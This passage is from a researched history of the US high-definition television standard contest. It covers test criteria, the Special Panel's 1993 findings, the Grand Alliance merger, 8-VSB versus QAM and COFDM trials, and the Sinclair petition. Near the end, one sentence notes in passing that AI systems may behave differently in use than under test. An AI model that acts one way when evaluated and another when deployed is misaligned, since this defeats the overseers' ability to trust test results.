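| Spectrum utilization | Accommodation percentage | Computer model using laboratory results |
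| Economics | Cost to broadcasters | Paper estimate |
| Economics | Cost to alternative media, such as cable | Paper estimate |
| Economics | Cost to consumers | Paper estimate |
| Technology | Audio and video quality | Tests |
| Technology | Transmission robustness | Tests |
| Technology | Scope of services and features | Paper analysis |
| Technology | Extensibility (room for later improvements) | Paper analysis |
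| Technology | Interoperability (working with cable, satellite, computers and other media) | Paper analysis |

Analysts estimated consumer costs from the proponents' block diagrams and counts of the circuits and pins on their proposed chips. They calculated the cost of materials for a 34-inch and a 56-inch set in 1998, assuming production of one million, and multiplied it by 2.5 to get a retail price. The display made up about 70 percent of the material cost under every system, so this method was unlikely to show much difference between them. The analysts' estimate for broadcasters covered only the equipment a station needed to pass on a network's program, not cameras or studios.

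For the three paper criteria in the technology group, engineers analyzed each system as certified. Laboratory tests could not have replaced this analysis, because nobody could measure in 1992 how well a system would accommodate an invention from 2005. Engineers could, however, check whether a system's data came in labeled packets that later equipment could identify or ignore.

The working party aimed to find the one system with the best balance across the criteria. The Special Panel, which Hopkins chaired, decided what counted as the best balance.

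### What went wrong

The consortium behind AD-HDTV ran late. The Christian Science Monitor's *Europeans Hit Snag in High-Definition TV Race* reported that its members requested more time. Instead of a longer slot, FCC officials offered them extra working hours during the one already scheduled, so that the laboratories could complete the key tests. This arrangement protected the rivals who had kept to the timetable without excluding the consortium, as a stricter rule might have done.

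A more serious flaw was that the video and film sequences for the two progressive systems, DSC-HDTV and CCDC, contained a lot of random noise as well as noise in horizontal streaks. Because noise changes from frame to frame, the encoder cannot predict it from the previous picture and uses data on it that could have gone to the scene. According to HDTV Magazine, the Special Panel acknowledged that the noise might have hurt the two systems but could not say by how much.

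The organizers controlled the reference picture carefully, but the systems did not all receive equally clean input. The 1995 tests offer some evidence that this mattered. The laboratory used less noisy source material for six of the camera sequences, and the merged system's progressive mode scored much better than the earlier progressive entries. The Advisory Committee credited both the cleaner material and the system itself, so the 1995 result does not show what the 1992 scores would have been with clean input.

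The panel thought hardware defects had probably affected all of the prototypes, and the Advisory Committee reported that errors in the machines sometimes delayed testing. Testing hardware guarded against designs that worked only in theory, but it also meant that a good design could do poorly because its prototype was badly built.

A later contest over sound shows how large that effect could be. In July 1993 the merged consortium and a group of audio experts ran a listening test of four versions of three digital sound systems. They found no statistical difference among the systems except on one piece of test material, where the Philips entry did clearly worse. Philips blamed a hardware fault and repaired it, and a retest that December found no statistical difference among the systems. But the committee had already approved Dolby's system in October, with Philips as the backup.

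The organizers excluded some data from the comparison. They discarded the first round's audio listening results because the judges had been inconsistent, and they left the resolution measurements out of the February 1993 report because of apparent irregularities. So experts later setting resolution targets for the merged system could not use the best first-round result and had to rely on assumptions, for example that a progressive system should resolve detail equal to 90 percent of its picture lines and an interlaced system 65 percent.

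### Changes to a system after its test

Every entrant learned from its own tests and from watching the others, and by late 1992 each wanted to change its design. According to Flaherty, who co-chaired the technical subgroup that handled the requests, the entrants submitted lists of improvements in November, towards the end of testing. The subgroup met on November 18 and approved many of them. Approval only gave an entrant permission to build the change, and the laboratory scores still applied to the version that had been tested.

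This rule was workable for picture quality and reception. It spared the committee from guessing how much an untested repair would help, and it gave companies a reason to report weaknesses, because they could ask for a retest. Its drawback was that the scores were partly out of date when the Special Panel met in February 1993.

The panel gave more weight to promised features on the criteria it judged on paper. Only AD-HDTV had a full structure of labeled data packets working when it was tested in the laboratory, and it received the highest rating for that feature. But the other three digital proponents had since committed to adopting one, and the panel found no significant difference among the four systems in extensibility.

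The panel recommended that the approved improvements be ready by March 15, 1993, and that the laboratories then retest the systems. James expected retesting to start in May and take about six weeks per system. The four proponents merged their designs that month, before the laboratories had retested the separate systems.

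## What did the tests find, and why was no winner chosen?

Five high-definition systems remained when the Special Panel met on February 8, 1993, to compare the laboratory results. James, who directed the cable tests, describes them as follows.

| System | Proponent | Scanning | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-MUSE | NHK | 1,125 lines, interlaced | Analog |
| DigiCipher | General Instrument and MIT | 1,050 lines, interlaced | Digital, 32-QAM |
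| DSC-HDTV | Zenith and AT&T | 787.5 lines, progressive | Digital, VSB with two or four levels |
| AD-HDTV | Sarnoff group | 1,050 lines, interlaced | Digital, two 32-QAM signals in one channel |
| CCDC | General Instrument and MIT | 787.5 lines, progressive | Digital, 32-QAM |

QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation) carries data on two radio waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and a 32-QAM transmitter switches among 32 combinations of their strengths. VSB (vestigial sideband) carries data as steps in the strength of a single wave. Such a signal normally has two mirror-image halves, and VSB removes most of one to save bandwidth.

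The panel met for four days and finished on February 11. Television Digest (1993), a trade newsletter, reported that the panel had eliminated Narrow-MUSE, found none of the four digital systems clearly superior or inferior, and recommended more tests for them.

### Why the panel dropped Narrow-MUSE

Narrow-MUSE did worst on spectrum. With any of the digital systems, the committee's computer model found a second channel for all 1,657 existing and planned stations. With Narrow-MUSE, according to Hopkins's account in HDTV Magazine, it found channels for 77.2 percent of stations using both the VHF and UHF bands, and for 73.7 percent using only UHF. That would have left roughly 380 stations unable to offer high definition over the air in the first case and 440 in the second. The UHF-only case was closer to the FCC's proposal of August 1992, which Flaherty reports would have put all the new channels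 in UHF and given one to every existing station.

Television Digest reported that Narrow-MUSE also could not give stations service areas as large as those they had with NTSC, while the digital systems generally gave them larger ones. The panel rated Narrow-MUSE's coverage significantly worse than that of the digital systems, both during and after the changeover.

One cause was the strong signal that the analog system, Narrow-MUSE, needed. The planners assumed a carrier-to-noise ratio of 38 decibels for it, against 15.4 (CCDC) to 18.4 (AD-HDTV) for the digital systems. DigiCipher and DSC-HDTV both needed 16 decibels, 22 fewer than Narrow-MUSE. Since every 10 decibels multiplies power by ten, a Narrow-MUSE station would have needed about 158 times (10^(22/10)) as much power as a station using either of those systems to reach the same home with the same antenna.

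That figure is less exact than it looks. Engineers judged the digital systems at the point where damage first became visible, but Narrow-MUSE's picture worsened gradually, so they had to choose a noise level at which to judge it. The "slightly annoying" level that James used for cable was 100 decibels, measured in a band 1 Hz wide. A 6 MHz channel contains six million times as much noise, or 67.8 decibels more, which reduces the 100 to about 32. The same conversion puts the digital systems within about 0.2 decibels of their broadcast figures, so the broadcast planners seem to have held Narrow-MUSE to a stricter standard than James did. At his level the gap shrinks to between 14 and 17 decibels, which means Narrow-MUSE still needs 25 to 50 times the power of the digital systems.

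Narrow-MUSE also tolerated interference poorly. It had to be 21 decibels stronger than an NTSC station on the same channel, or about 126 times as powerful, while no digital system needed more than 8.1 decibels. A Narrow-MUSE signal had to be 31 decibels stronger than another Narrow-MUSE signal on its channel, compared with 16.4 to 19.1 decibels for digital signals. The gap was wider for neighboring channels. Narrow-MUSE had to be 28 decibels stronger than an NTSC signal on the channel just below, while the digital systems could withstand an NTSC signal 30 to 43 decibels stronger than their own. Stations this vulnerable to interference have to be far apart, so a crowded band doesn't have room for enough of them.

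The digital systems also coped much better than Narrow-MUSE with fixed echoes, by about 20 decibels, and with two defects common in cable equipment. James reports that Narrow-MUSE showed damage when unsteady power supplies varied the signal by 1 percent, against 3 percent for NTSC and more than 10 percent for the digital systems. It was far more sensitive to the other defect, phase noise, which is slight unsteadiness in the circuits that move a signal from one frequency to another. Narrow-MUSE took over eight seconds to show an identifiable picture after a channel change.

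### What Narrow-MUSE did better

Picture quality alone would not have eliminated Narrow-MUSE. James ranked it third of the five systems on material transferred from film, ahead of both progressive digital systems. The systems did not differ significantly overall on still pictures. Narrow-MUSE came last on a moving computer graphic. Under extended coverage conditions, the Ottawa laboratory compared the picture quality of only Narrow-MUSE, DSC-HDTV and AD-HDTV, and Narrow-MUSE was clearly the best.

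Narrow-MUSE had other advantages. Its picture faded gradually at the edge of a station's range instead of vanishing. Most cable operators checked their networks by sweeping a strong test signal across the channels. During these sweeps, Narrow-MUSE lost a few lines of the picture, much as NTSC did, while the digital systems froze or showed errors.

At equal power, Narrow-MUSE also interfered less with existing stations. An NTSC signal had to be only 16.8 decibels stronger than a Narrow-MUSE signal on the same channel to escape visible interference, compared with 34 to 36 decibels for a digital signal. Narrow-MUSE could therefore transmit about 18 decibels more power than a typical digital system with the same effect on NTSC viewers, but on the planners' figures it needed about 22 decibels more to reach the same homes. This net disadvantage of roughly 4 decibels is consistent with Television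 Digest's report that the panel expected Narrow-MUSE to add interference. With James's more lenient standard for an acceptable picture, the two kinds of system would have been about even on this measure. The interference Narrow-MUSE suffered was a stronger argument against it than the interference it caused.

According to James, the committee also concluded that Narrow-MUSE could not be expected to match the capability of the digital systems even with further work, and so removed it from the contest.

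### Why the four digital systems had no clear order

The digital systems differed most clearly in picture quality. For most kinds of material, viewers rated the two interlaced systems, DigiCipher and AD-HDTV, on average only about 0.3 of a grade below the studio reference. They rated the two progressive systems, DSC-HDTV and CCDC, lower. Hopkins told Television Digest that the interlaced systems were "clearly superior" on picture quality, but the panel could not determine how much of the gap came from the noisy source material supplied for the progressive systems. The progressive systems did best on a computer graphic that tested fine vertical detail in motion.

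The two progressive systems had a slight lead in coverage. The lead was small because about 1,200 of the 1,657 stations would have at least matched their NTSC service area with any of the four systems.

The other tests produced a different leader almost every time, as Hopkins's account of the panel's findings shows.

| Test or criterion | Best digital system or systems |
|---|---|
| Live video and film | DigiCipher, AD-HDTV |
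| Moving computer graphic | DSC-HDTV, CCDC |
| Noisy source material | DigiCipher, AD-HDTV |
| Abrupt scene changes | AD-HDTV |
| Repeated encoding and decoding | DigiCipher |
| Scenes designed to overload the encoder | DigiCipher, CCDC |
| Fixed echoes | AD-HDTV |
| Changing echoes | DigiCipher, CCDC |
| Bursts of electrical noise | DSC-HDTV |
| Interference from NTSC on the same channel | AD-HDTV |
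| Interference from a digital signal on the same channel | DigiCipher, CCDC |
| Interference from neighboring channels | DSC-HDTV |
| Speed of recovery after losing the signal | AD-HDTV |
| Finding a signal amid noise and interference | DSC-HDTV, with AD-HDTV close behind |
| Working with computers | DSC-HDTV, CCDC |

Each system also had faults. AD-HDTV needed significantly more average transmitting power than the others and took two to six seconds to show a picture after a channel change, while the other digital systems took less than a second. DSC-HDTV was the slowest to recover from a lost signal, generally taking two to five seconds. DigiCipher and CCDC needed much better conditions than the other two to find a signal when both noise and interference were present. DSC-HDTV and AD-HDTV had features meant to soften the sudden failure typical of digital reception, but the panel thought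 these would help only with short, infrequent fades.

To rank the systems, the panel would have had to decide how much each result mattered, because the planners had left the balance among the ten criteria to its judgment. Anyone who put pictures first would have preferred DigiCipher or AD-HDTV, while those who put coverage or computers first would have preferred DSC-HDTV or CCDC. A formula could have scored the four systems, but the weights chosen would have determined the winner. Narrow-MUSE had been easier to judge because it failed on something the FCC had already said it wanted, a second channel for every station.

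Large differences between the systems were also not always important. Cable amplifiers create stray signals when they mix channels, and James measured two kinds. For the kind produced by combinations of three carriers, DSC-HDTV tolerated interference 22 decibels stronger than CCDC did. For the kind produced by pairs of carriers, CCDC did best, tolerating interference 8 decibels stronger than DSC-HDTV did. But all four systems resisted both kinds far better than NTSC, which cable networks were already built to carry. The panel judged that every digital system had adequate margins.

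The panel treated the systems as indistinguishable on cost, so cost did not help it choose a winner. Its estimates for the equipment a station would need ranged from $1,700,500 to $1,785,500, a spread of about 5 percent, with Narrow-MUSE included. The materials for a 34-inch set would cost between $978 and $1,048, depending on the system. The analysts multiplied by 2.5 to estimate the retail price, which puts the cheapest and most expensive sets about $175 apart.

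It also doubted that any system was ready. Flaherty writes that all of them produced good pictures in 6 MHz, but none performed well enough to become the standard without its promised improvements. The engineers had no minimum scores to apply, so this was their overall judgment. John Abel of the National Association of Broadcasters wanted all the systems to interfere less with NTSC. The tests suggested that few existing stations would suffer significant interference, but those that would were in the big cities, where most viewers lived.

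Each system's proponents read the same data in their own favor. General Instrument claimed that no system had a better picture than DigiCipher, but conceded that its radio results were not the best. Zenith pointed to DSC-HDTV's radio results and blamed its weaker pictures on faulty implementation and source material. The Sarnoff group said that AD-HDTV had won or tied on all ten criteria, and that the committee should throw out the neighboring-channel results that counted against it. Jae Lim, who led MIT's work, argued that only progressive scanning made sense for a standard that would last decades. Some of these claims were stronger than the evidence, but every proponent had some real result to cite, and the panel had no agreed rule for weighing the results.

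### Retest or combine

The full Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service met on February 24, 1993, and offered the proponents a choice between a second round of tests and combining their work into one system. The committee had written in 1991 that if every system proved inadequate, which it thought unlikely, the proponents might build a new design from elements of each. By early February, the companies were in what Television Digest called "serious talks" about a merger.

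The committee's final report gives three reasons for preferring a merger. The systems were growing more alike as their makers learned from one another, so choosing among them was becoming harder. Everyone would have to spend time and money on retesting. Most importantly, a single system with the best features of each might be better than any of them.

There was good evidence that the systems were converging. For example, the other proponents had committed to labeled data packets like AD-HDTV's. Joseph Donahue, a senior executive at Thomson, which belonged to the Sarnoff group, predicted that retests would show the systems closer together than before. His company hoped to reach a deal, so it had reason to play down what a second round might find.

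The March 1 issue of Television Digest (1993) quotes an estimate by General Instrument's chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defense secretary, that the second round would cost $2.5 million, or $8 million to $10 million with development and test costs included. He complained that the committee members who voted for retesting had no money at stake and might gain from delay, because it postponed their own spending on high definition. He suggested retesting only a winner and a backup, or choosing immediately between interlaced and progressive scanning. The members voted unanimously to retest all four systems, and a lottery put DigiCipher first in the testing order.

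The vote probably encouraged the merger, because a company that refused to combine now faced another expensive round of tests with an uncertain outcome. Donahue said that the prospect of retesting gave the companies "some real incentive" to resolve their differences. Wiley told the committee's members that retesting should go ahead if there was no alliance by March 15, and that a merged system would have to be at least as good as the best one tested. The talks continued past that date while the organizers kept planning for retests in May.

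Some broadcasters were uneasy about the merger. Edward Fritts, president of the National Association of Broadcasters, said that competition had served the process well. He feared that neither broadcasters nor the public would benefit unless the merged system was substantially better than any existing entry. His worry was reasonable, because after a merger no rival would be left to outperform a mediocre compromise.

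Wiley told TV Tech 25 years later that he had also wanted a single solution because it avoided the lawsuits that losing companies might have brought. Paul Misener, the committee's executive director, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vying HDTV Groups Find Accord on Joint Standard* that an alliance greatly reduced the time and cost of producing the technology. The saving in time is doubtful. Broadcasting & Cable (1993) expected a final choice in early 1994 whichever path the committee took, and the committee did not recommend the merged system until November 1995. But retests might also have run late, as the first round had, and a lawsuit could have added years.

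### The agreement of May 24, 1993

The hardest subject in the talks was scanning. Interlaced systems had produced the best pictures in the tests, but progressive scanning suited computers. Lim told Television Digest that the parties could compromise on dollars but not between interlaced and progressive. Robert Rast of General Instrument described "truly religious fervor" about the question. The business terms were also complicated. The companies already had contracts with one another, and members of the Sarnoff group were checking whether a merger would raise antitrust problems.

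Computer companies added pressure from outside. The Los Angeles Times' *Rivals Agree to Combine Standard for HDTV Systems* (1993) reports that, a week before the announcement, the largest of them threatened to break ranks unless the standard made it easy to exchange information with computers.

Wiley recalls that the last meeting, at a Washington hotel, almost ended without a deal. Robert Graves of AT&T called to say the talks had failed, and Wiley told him to stay there and went over. He asked the companies whether they could at least agree on a widescreen picture with more than 1,000 lines, and they could. MIT was the last to accept, after Wiley urged Lim to call his superiors in Boston.

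On May 24, AT&T, General Instrument, MIT, Philips, the Sarnoff center, Thomson and Zenith announced the Digital HDTV Grand Alliance. They proposed to include both kinds of scanning, with a 720-line progressive format and a 960-line interlaced one. Film would be broadcast in progressive form from the first day of service. Sets with screens of 34 inches or more would display at least 787.5 lines progressively, and the companies promised to move to a progressive format of more than 1,000 lines as soon as feasible. MIT disagreed in a footnote, saying that an exclusively progressive standard from the beginning would serve the country best.

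The alliance left the sound system and the transmission method to further comparative tests. Wiley had warned the proponents not to bring the committee a finished design that it could only accept or reject, and the committee's technical subgroup changed the proposal. The subgroup replaced the 960-line format with one of 1,080 lines, as a standards body had suggested. It also required the compression and data packets to be compatible with MPEG-2, the international standard still being developed, although the alliance had wanted its own enhancements.

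For transmission, the alliance planned in October 1993 to compare 32-QAM, favored by General Instrument, with four-level and six-level versions of Zenith's VSB. An eight-level version of VSB won, and the committee approved it in February 1994. Tests could settle the choice of transmission method more easily than the choice among whole systems, probably because every candidate had to do the same thing, which was to carry a given amount of data reliably over a 6 MHz channel. But scanning served broadcasters, film studios and computer makers with different needs, and measurements could not determine whose needs should come first.

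### Did the contest fail?

On one reading, the testing failed. Its purpose was to find the best system, but after 18 months the committee concluded that none was good enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HDTV Testing Yields No Clear Winner* (1993). Broadcasting & Cable wrote that the committee, "try as it might", could not call any of the four much better or worse than another. The FCC also missed its 1993 target for choosing a standard. The laboratories never retested the four improved systems, so nobody knows whether a second round would have found a clear difference between them.

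On the other reading, the contest did what the FCC needed. It removed a design that could not have given every station a second channel, even though that design came from the broadcaster with the longest experience of high definition. It exposed faults that the companies then worked to fix, and it made them explain their designs to rivals, who could learn from them. FCC commissioner Ervin Duggan told the committee that the process vindicated managed competition and was a model for industrial policy. However, his own agency had set up the process, and he spoke before anyone had built the merged system.

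That system later outperformed all four of its predecessors. TV Technology's *HDTV Standards Group Celebrates 30th Anniversary* credits the alliance for this, but the contest deserves some of the credit because the alliance chose from parts that laboratories had already tested. The merged system also had two more years of development, so its lead over the 1992 prototypes cannot show how much the merger itself contributed.

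The second reading fits the outcome better, because the FCC wanted one good standard and had little use for a ranking of companies. That outcome depended on engineers being able to combine one company's transmission method, another's data packets and a third's sound system in one machine. If the entries had been impossible to combine, the committee would have had to retest them and then choose, with no agreement on how much coverage to give up for a better picture.

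## Did the tests predict how the system would work in homes?

The tests predicted reception well for homes with good outdoor antennas but poorly for those with small indoor ones. They also could not resolve the dispute over whether the standard should include interlaced pictures, which delayed the FCC's decision in 1996.

### VSB against QAM

In early 1994 the Grand Alliance still had to choose a transmission method. The companies first planned to test the candidates privately, then invited the Advisory Committee to take part so that it would not have to review the results afterwards. Shortly before the tests began, Zenith switched to 8-VSB, the eight-level version of its system, and General Instrument raised the data rate of its high-capacity QAM system for cable, as James describes in *High Definition Television*.

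The laboratories had only transmitters and receivers and no pictures to watch, so staff counted bit errors. They set the limit at three errors per million bits, the rate at which they estimated that damage would start to show. A receiver had to stay within the limit for three consecutive 20-second periods. James gives the cable results for the two systems that could also be used for broadcasting.

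| Cable test | 32-QAM | 8-VSB |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, lowest workable ratio of signal to noise | 14.8 dB | 14.8 dB |
| Stray signals from three carriers, lowest workable ratio | 32.0 dB | 12.6 dB |
| Stray signals from pairs of carriers, lowest workable ratio | 10.6 dB | 28.5 dB |
| Phase noise, lowest workable ratio | 81.3 dB | 77.1 dB |
| Longest noise burst tolerated ten times a second | 60 microseconds | 190 microseconds |
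| Power-supply variation tolerated | at least 15.2% | 7.7% |
| Time to start delivering data | 1.1 seconds | just over 0.5 seconds |
| Data rate | 19.2 Mbit/s | 18.8 Mbit/s |

VSB did better on most of the tests, including the broadcast ones, and QAM became the backup. James thought the two methods were very close in theory and attributed the differences to how each company had built its machine. For example, 8-VSB became less tolerant of random noise as staff reduced the stray signals from three carriers, apparently because a filter kept switching on and off. The comparison was a sound basis for choosing between the two prototypes, but weaker evidence about which method would be better in a well-made television set.

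### Reception around Charlotte

Engineers tested 8-VSB in Charlotte in the spring of 1994 to see how hills, buildings and electrical noise affected reception. *Testing of the Grand Alliance HDTV Transmission Subsystem* (Cohen and Tawil, 1995) describes measurements at 199 sites up to 55 miles from the transmitter. At each site, a truck with a consumer antenna raised to 30 feet received both NTSC and digital signals. The digital signal's average power was one-sixteenth of the NTSC signal's peak power. Planners had calculated that the two signals would cover the same area at that ratio.

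Digital reception counted as satisfactory if it had no more than three errors per million bits, and NTSC reception did if two expert observers judged the damage to the picture no worse than "slightly annoying".

| Channel | Sites measured | Satisfactory NTSC | Satisfactory digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 (UHF) | 199 | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| 6 (VHF) | 169 | 39.6% | 81.7% |

The digital signal therefore did better than the planners had promised. At sites where the NTSC picture on channel 53 was slightly annoying, the digital signal could typically lose another 20 decibels, or 99 percent of its power, before it failed.

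By transmitting on channel 6 to a real city, the team found unexpected problems in homes that they could hardly have discovered in a laboratory. Almost half the sites had moderate to very strong electrical noise that pulsed in step with the power supply, and nearby FM radio stations interfered at a few. Cable subscribers complained that the test transmissions were spoiling their own channel 6. Cohen and Tawil thought the signal most often got in through wiring that people had added themselves, for instance to connect a video recorder. The engineers had to shorten the channel 6 tests and skip 30 sites.

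### The complete system in 1995

Laboratories tested the whole merged system between March and August 1995. The Advisory Committee on Advanced Television Service compared the results with targets. For most measures, the target was the best result that any of the four original digital systems had achieved.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier-to-noise ratio needed | below 15.6 dB | 15.19 dB |
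| Strength needed relative to NTSC on the same channel | below 3.5 dB | 1.81 dB |
| Loss of quality on ordinary scenes, 1,080-line interlaced | at most 0.3 grade | 0.12 grade |
| Loss of quality on ordinary scenes, 720-line progressive | at most 0.3 grade | 0.11 grade |
| Vertical detail, still picture, 720 lines | 325 | 275 (missed by 15%) |
| Vertical detail, fast motion, 720 lines | 260 | 210 (missed by 19%) |
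| Vertical color detail, still picture, 1,080 lines | 175 | 140 (missed by 20%) |
| Diagonal color detail, fast motion, 1,080 lines | 195 | 135 (missed by 31%) |

The last four rows give how many light-and-dark or color cycles fit into the height of the picture. The first two rows show that the system needed less signal than any of its predecessors. In the committee's computer model, 98.85 percent of stations had a digital service area at least 80 percent as large as their NTSC one.

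The system missed its targets for fine detail, but the misses were less serious than they seemed. The targets rested on assumptions, and the committee conceded that the assumption about progressive pictures may have been too optimistic. The shortfall in vertical color detail followed from a design choice that avoided smearing in moving scenes. Viewers hardly noticed the missing detail. They could not reliably tell 19 of the 26 test sequences from the studio reference in the interlaced mode, and 21 in the progressive mode. Expert observers found the pictures clearly better than those of any earlier system.

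The 1995 tests also revealed a harm that the earlier rounds had missed. Until then the laboratories had judged interference with NTSC only by the picture. In 1995 they also listened to the sound, and found that a digital station on the channel just above an NTSC station spoiled the sound on many NTSC sets before it spoiled the picture. On a typical set, the digital signal could be about 50 times as strong as the NTSC signal before it spoiled the picture, but only about 16 times as strong before it spoiled the sound. The interference must have been present in the earlier tests too. The committee used the stricter figure in its coverage estimates.

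Echoes received less attention. The laboratories tested echoes that changed over time and echoes that arrived up to 18 microseconds after the main signal, a detour of about 5.4 kilometers. The results were as good as or better than those of the first round. But the committee had set no target for tolerance of echoes alone, so no result would have counted as a failure.

Field tests of the complete system followed in Charlotte in July and August. Engineers deliberately returned to difficult sites from the 1994 survey. Service was satisfactory at all 28 sites with a moderate or strong signal, and at all but one of the sites with a weak signal above the limit measured in the laboratory. It was also satisfactory at two of the seven sites at or below that limit. On channel 53, the laboratory limit thus predicted quite accurately where the picture would disappear. The engineers could not properly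 analyze channel 6 because they had too few sites and too much electrical noise.

Ten of the sites were homes, where the team tried a set-top antenna indoors and an antenna on a mast outside. The final report gave no separate result for the indoor antennas. Even if it had, ten homes around one medium-sized city could not represent apartments surrounded by tall buildings.

### The rival that the laboratories never tested

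An 8-VSB transmitter sends one rapid series of signal levels, more than 10 million a second. An echo delayed by 18 microseconds lands on data sent nearly 200 levels later, and the receiver has to calculate the echo and subtract it. Europe chose coded orthogonal frequency division multiplexing (COFDM), which spreads the data over many narrow carriers that each change slowly. After each change, a COFDM receiver waits while echoes of the previous signal may still be arriving. With a waiting period of 64 microseconds, it can disregard echoes that have traveled up to 19 kilometers farther than the main signal. Several transmitters can share one channel, because the receiver can treat a second transmitter's signal as an echo of the first.

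An industry consortium asked the committee to consider COFDM in early 1994. By then VSB had won the comparison with QAM, and the committee agreed to test a newcomer only if it was "demonstrably superior". On July 20, 1995, a group of experts questioned the consortium about its modem, the unit that converts data to and from a radio signal. They found several problems:

- The prototype took eight to ten seconds to lock onto a signal.
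- Echoes did much more harm when they moved, even if they took 20 seconds to go through one cycle. Its tolerance then fell by 6 decibels, to about a quarter of the echo power.
- It relied on a laboratory frequency generator that was far more stable than the tuners planned for 8-VSB sets.
- Its power peaks were higher, and it probably needed a slightly stronger signal. The experts put the cost in coverage at 2 to 4 decibels.
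- The consortium showed how extra transmitters could improve one Los Angeles station's coverage, but ignored the other stations on the same mountain and the effect on neighboring markets.

The experts unanimously concluded that the modem was not ready for testing and that the consortium had not shown COFDM to be superior in most markets. A week later, the consortium asked for another hearing, and the experts refused.

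These were good reasons not to adopt that modem in 1995, but weaker reasons not to test it. The experts themselves noted that the committee had earlier accepted prototypes that used similar laboratory generators. In 1990, General Instrument had needed only a credible design and a payment to enter, while the COFDM consortium had to show that its system could beat an approved one before it could be tested.

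Both sides later simplified this history. The Consumer Electronics Manufacturers Association told the FCC in 1999 that the selection had covered how well both methods handled echoes. The experts had discussed echoes, but the committee's laboratories never tested the two methods side by side. Harvey Arnold, a public television engineer who later joined a company that campaigned for COFDM, said in Current's *Uneasy dilemma for public TV* that he had to vote against COFDM because no hardware was available to test. A prototype did exist by 1995, but the experts found it inadequate.

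### Complaints from living rooms

Digital sets went on sale in 1998, and some worked badly indoors. Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owned television stations and employed Arnold, ran demonstrations in downtown Baltimore in 1999. Its engineers connected two 8-VSB receivers and two COFDM receivers to a simple bow-tie antenna, turned the antenna through a full circle, and recorded the directions in which each receiver produced a picture. The COFDM receivers generally did better. In October Sinclair petitioned the FCC to let stations use either method. *Sinclair Broadcast Group's FCC Petition* (HDTV Magazine, 1999) reports that several hundred stations backed the petition.

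The FCC's own engineers had just compared the methods in *DTV Report on COFDM and 8-VSB Performance* (Franca and Stillwell, 1999). In a summary of the study, the FCC (1999) reported how often 8-VSB had worked in field tests in several cities.

| Type of city | Outdoor antenna | Indoor antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Few or moderate obstructions | 80–95% | 75–100% |
| Many obstructions | 63–79% | 31–40% |

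Sinclair had therefore found a real problem. The engineers agreed that COFDM coped better with strong or moving echoes. But 8-VSB needed less transmitter power for the same coverage, carried about 5 percent more data and resisted bursts of electrical noise better. The engineers estimated that in the ten largest markets COFDM would gain viewers near the transmitter and lose them at the edges, and that the overall difference would be small.

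They also suggested why the 1995 tests had given no warning. A receiver's adaptive equalizer, the circuit that removes echoes, works only up to a certain delay. The sets in Sinclair's demonstration seem to have handled delays of about 10 microseconds or less, while the engineers mentioned 22 as a reasonable minimum. The laboratories had tested the 1995 prototype with echoes delayed by up to 18 microseconds. The American standard specified the signal and left the quality of receivers to their makers, so a good result for the prototype did not guarantee that sets in stores would perform as well. AI systems may also behave differently in use than under test, but here the cause was simply that manufacturers had rushed sets to market with immature equalizers.

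The FCC voted 5 to 0 to reject the petition in February 2000, according to the trade magazine TWICE. In its letter to Sinclair, the FCC (2000) called the problem a shortcoming of early receivers, not a flaw in the standard. It also feared that two standards would leave people with sets that worked in one city but not another. Sinclair wanted an industry group to report on adding COFDM within 120 days. The FCC considered that deadline unrealistic because Europe and Japan used different versions of COFDM, each with many settings to choose. In January 2001, the FCC again found no reason to add COFDM (Federal Register, 2001).

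Other tests partly supported Sinclair. Brazil's broadcasting and television engineering associations and the American network NBC compared the systems and found 8-VSB weaker against echoes, according to HDTV Magazine (2000). Brazil's trials also showed that the Japanese multi-carrier system could overcome one of COFDM's weaknesses. The Japanese system spread the data over a longer period, so a burst of noise damaged scattered bits that the receiver could repair, as TV Technology's *Modulation Standard Debate Intensifies* explains. Brazil adopted a version of it in 2006. NBC stayed with 8-VSB despite its own results, as Narayana (2000) reported in *Tide Turns Against COFDM*.

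Later American trials were less favorable to COFDM. *Tests Support 8VSB*, in TV Technology, reported early results from around Washington and Baltimore, where outdoor reception succeeded in 75 percent of attempts with 8-VSB and 48 percent with COFDM. In Cleveland, the figures were 73 and 60 percent. Neither method worked well indoors. Results could differ so much between trials because each group of testers chose its own sites, antennas and receivers, and COFDM's advantage appeared mainly where echoes were strong and the transmitter was close.

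Receivers did improve. Inglis and Means (2001), in *A Study of ATSC (8-VSB) DTV Coverage in Washington, DC*, tested five receivers from successive generations around the area for the FCC. The newest prototypes needed 2 to 3 decibels less signal than the oldest sets at ordinary sites, and 6 to 7 decibels less at sites picked for strong echoes. With an antenna on a 30-foot mast, digital reception was perfect in 99 percent of observations, and NTSC was acceptable in 67 percent. With indoor-type antennas on a 7-foot tripod, the figures were 85 and 27 percent. The tripod results overstate how well digital television would work in homes, because the team set up the tripod outdoors, with no walls in the way, and switched to a better antenna when the bow-tie failed. Inglis and Means credited the controversy with speeding up work on equalizers. The FCC's laboratory later tested sets that consumers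 could buy, in Martin (2005), *Tests of ATSC 8-VSB Reception Performance of Consumer Digital Television Receivers*.

ATSC 3.0, a newer U.S. standard that the FCC has let stations adopt voluntarily since 2017, also uses multiple carriers, in a method related to COFDM. This suggests that the committee's measures favored reach over easy reception, though the experts may still have been right in 1995, since their main objections concerned the cost and immaturity of the hardware at the time. The planners' coverage model assumed a good directional antenna, so the measures were unlikely to capture COFDM's strength, which was reception on a small antenna.

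### The industry that arrived late

The FCC left computer makers off the original committee, and by the time they got involved, the proponents had committed to their scanning formats. The final standard allowed 18 combinations of line count, picture shape and frame rate, including four interlaced ones, which computer makers opposed. The Grand Alliance had promised a progressive format of more than 1,000 lines, but nobody could yet compress one at 60 frames a second into a 6 MHz channel.

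The computer industry was divided over the standard when the committee recommended it. The Computer Systems Policy Project (1995), an association of large computer companies, endorsed the standard that November, asking only that the interlaced high-definition formats be phased out as soon as progressive technology allowed. Apple raised many more objections, and Digital Equipment, another computer maker, circulated a point-by-point rebuttal.

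Opposition hardened in 1996, when a computer industry coalition urged the FCC to adopt no standard or, failing that, a single progressive format of 480 lines to which stations could add high definition. It argued that the full list of formats would make receivers more expensive. Film makers also disliked interlacing, and objected that offering only two picture shapes would lead stations to crop widescreen films. Broadcasters replied that they needed interlacing for archive material and for news shot in poor light.

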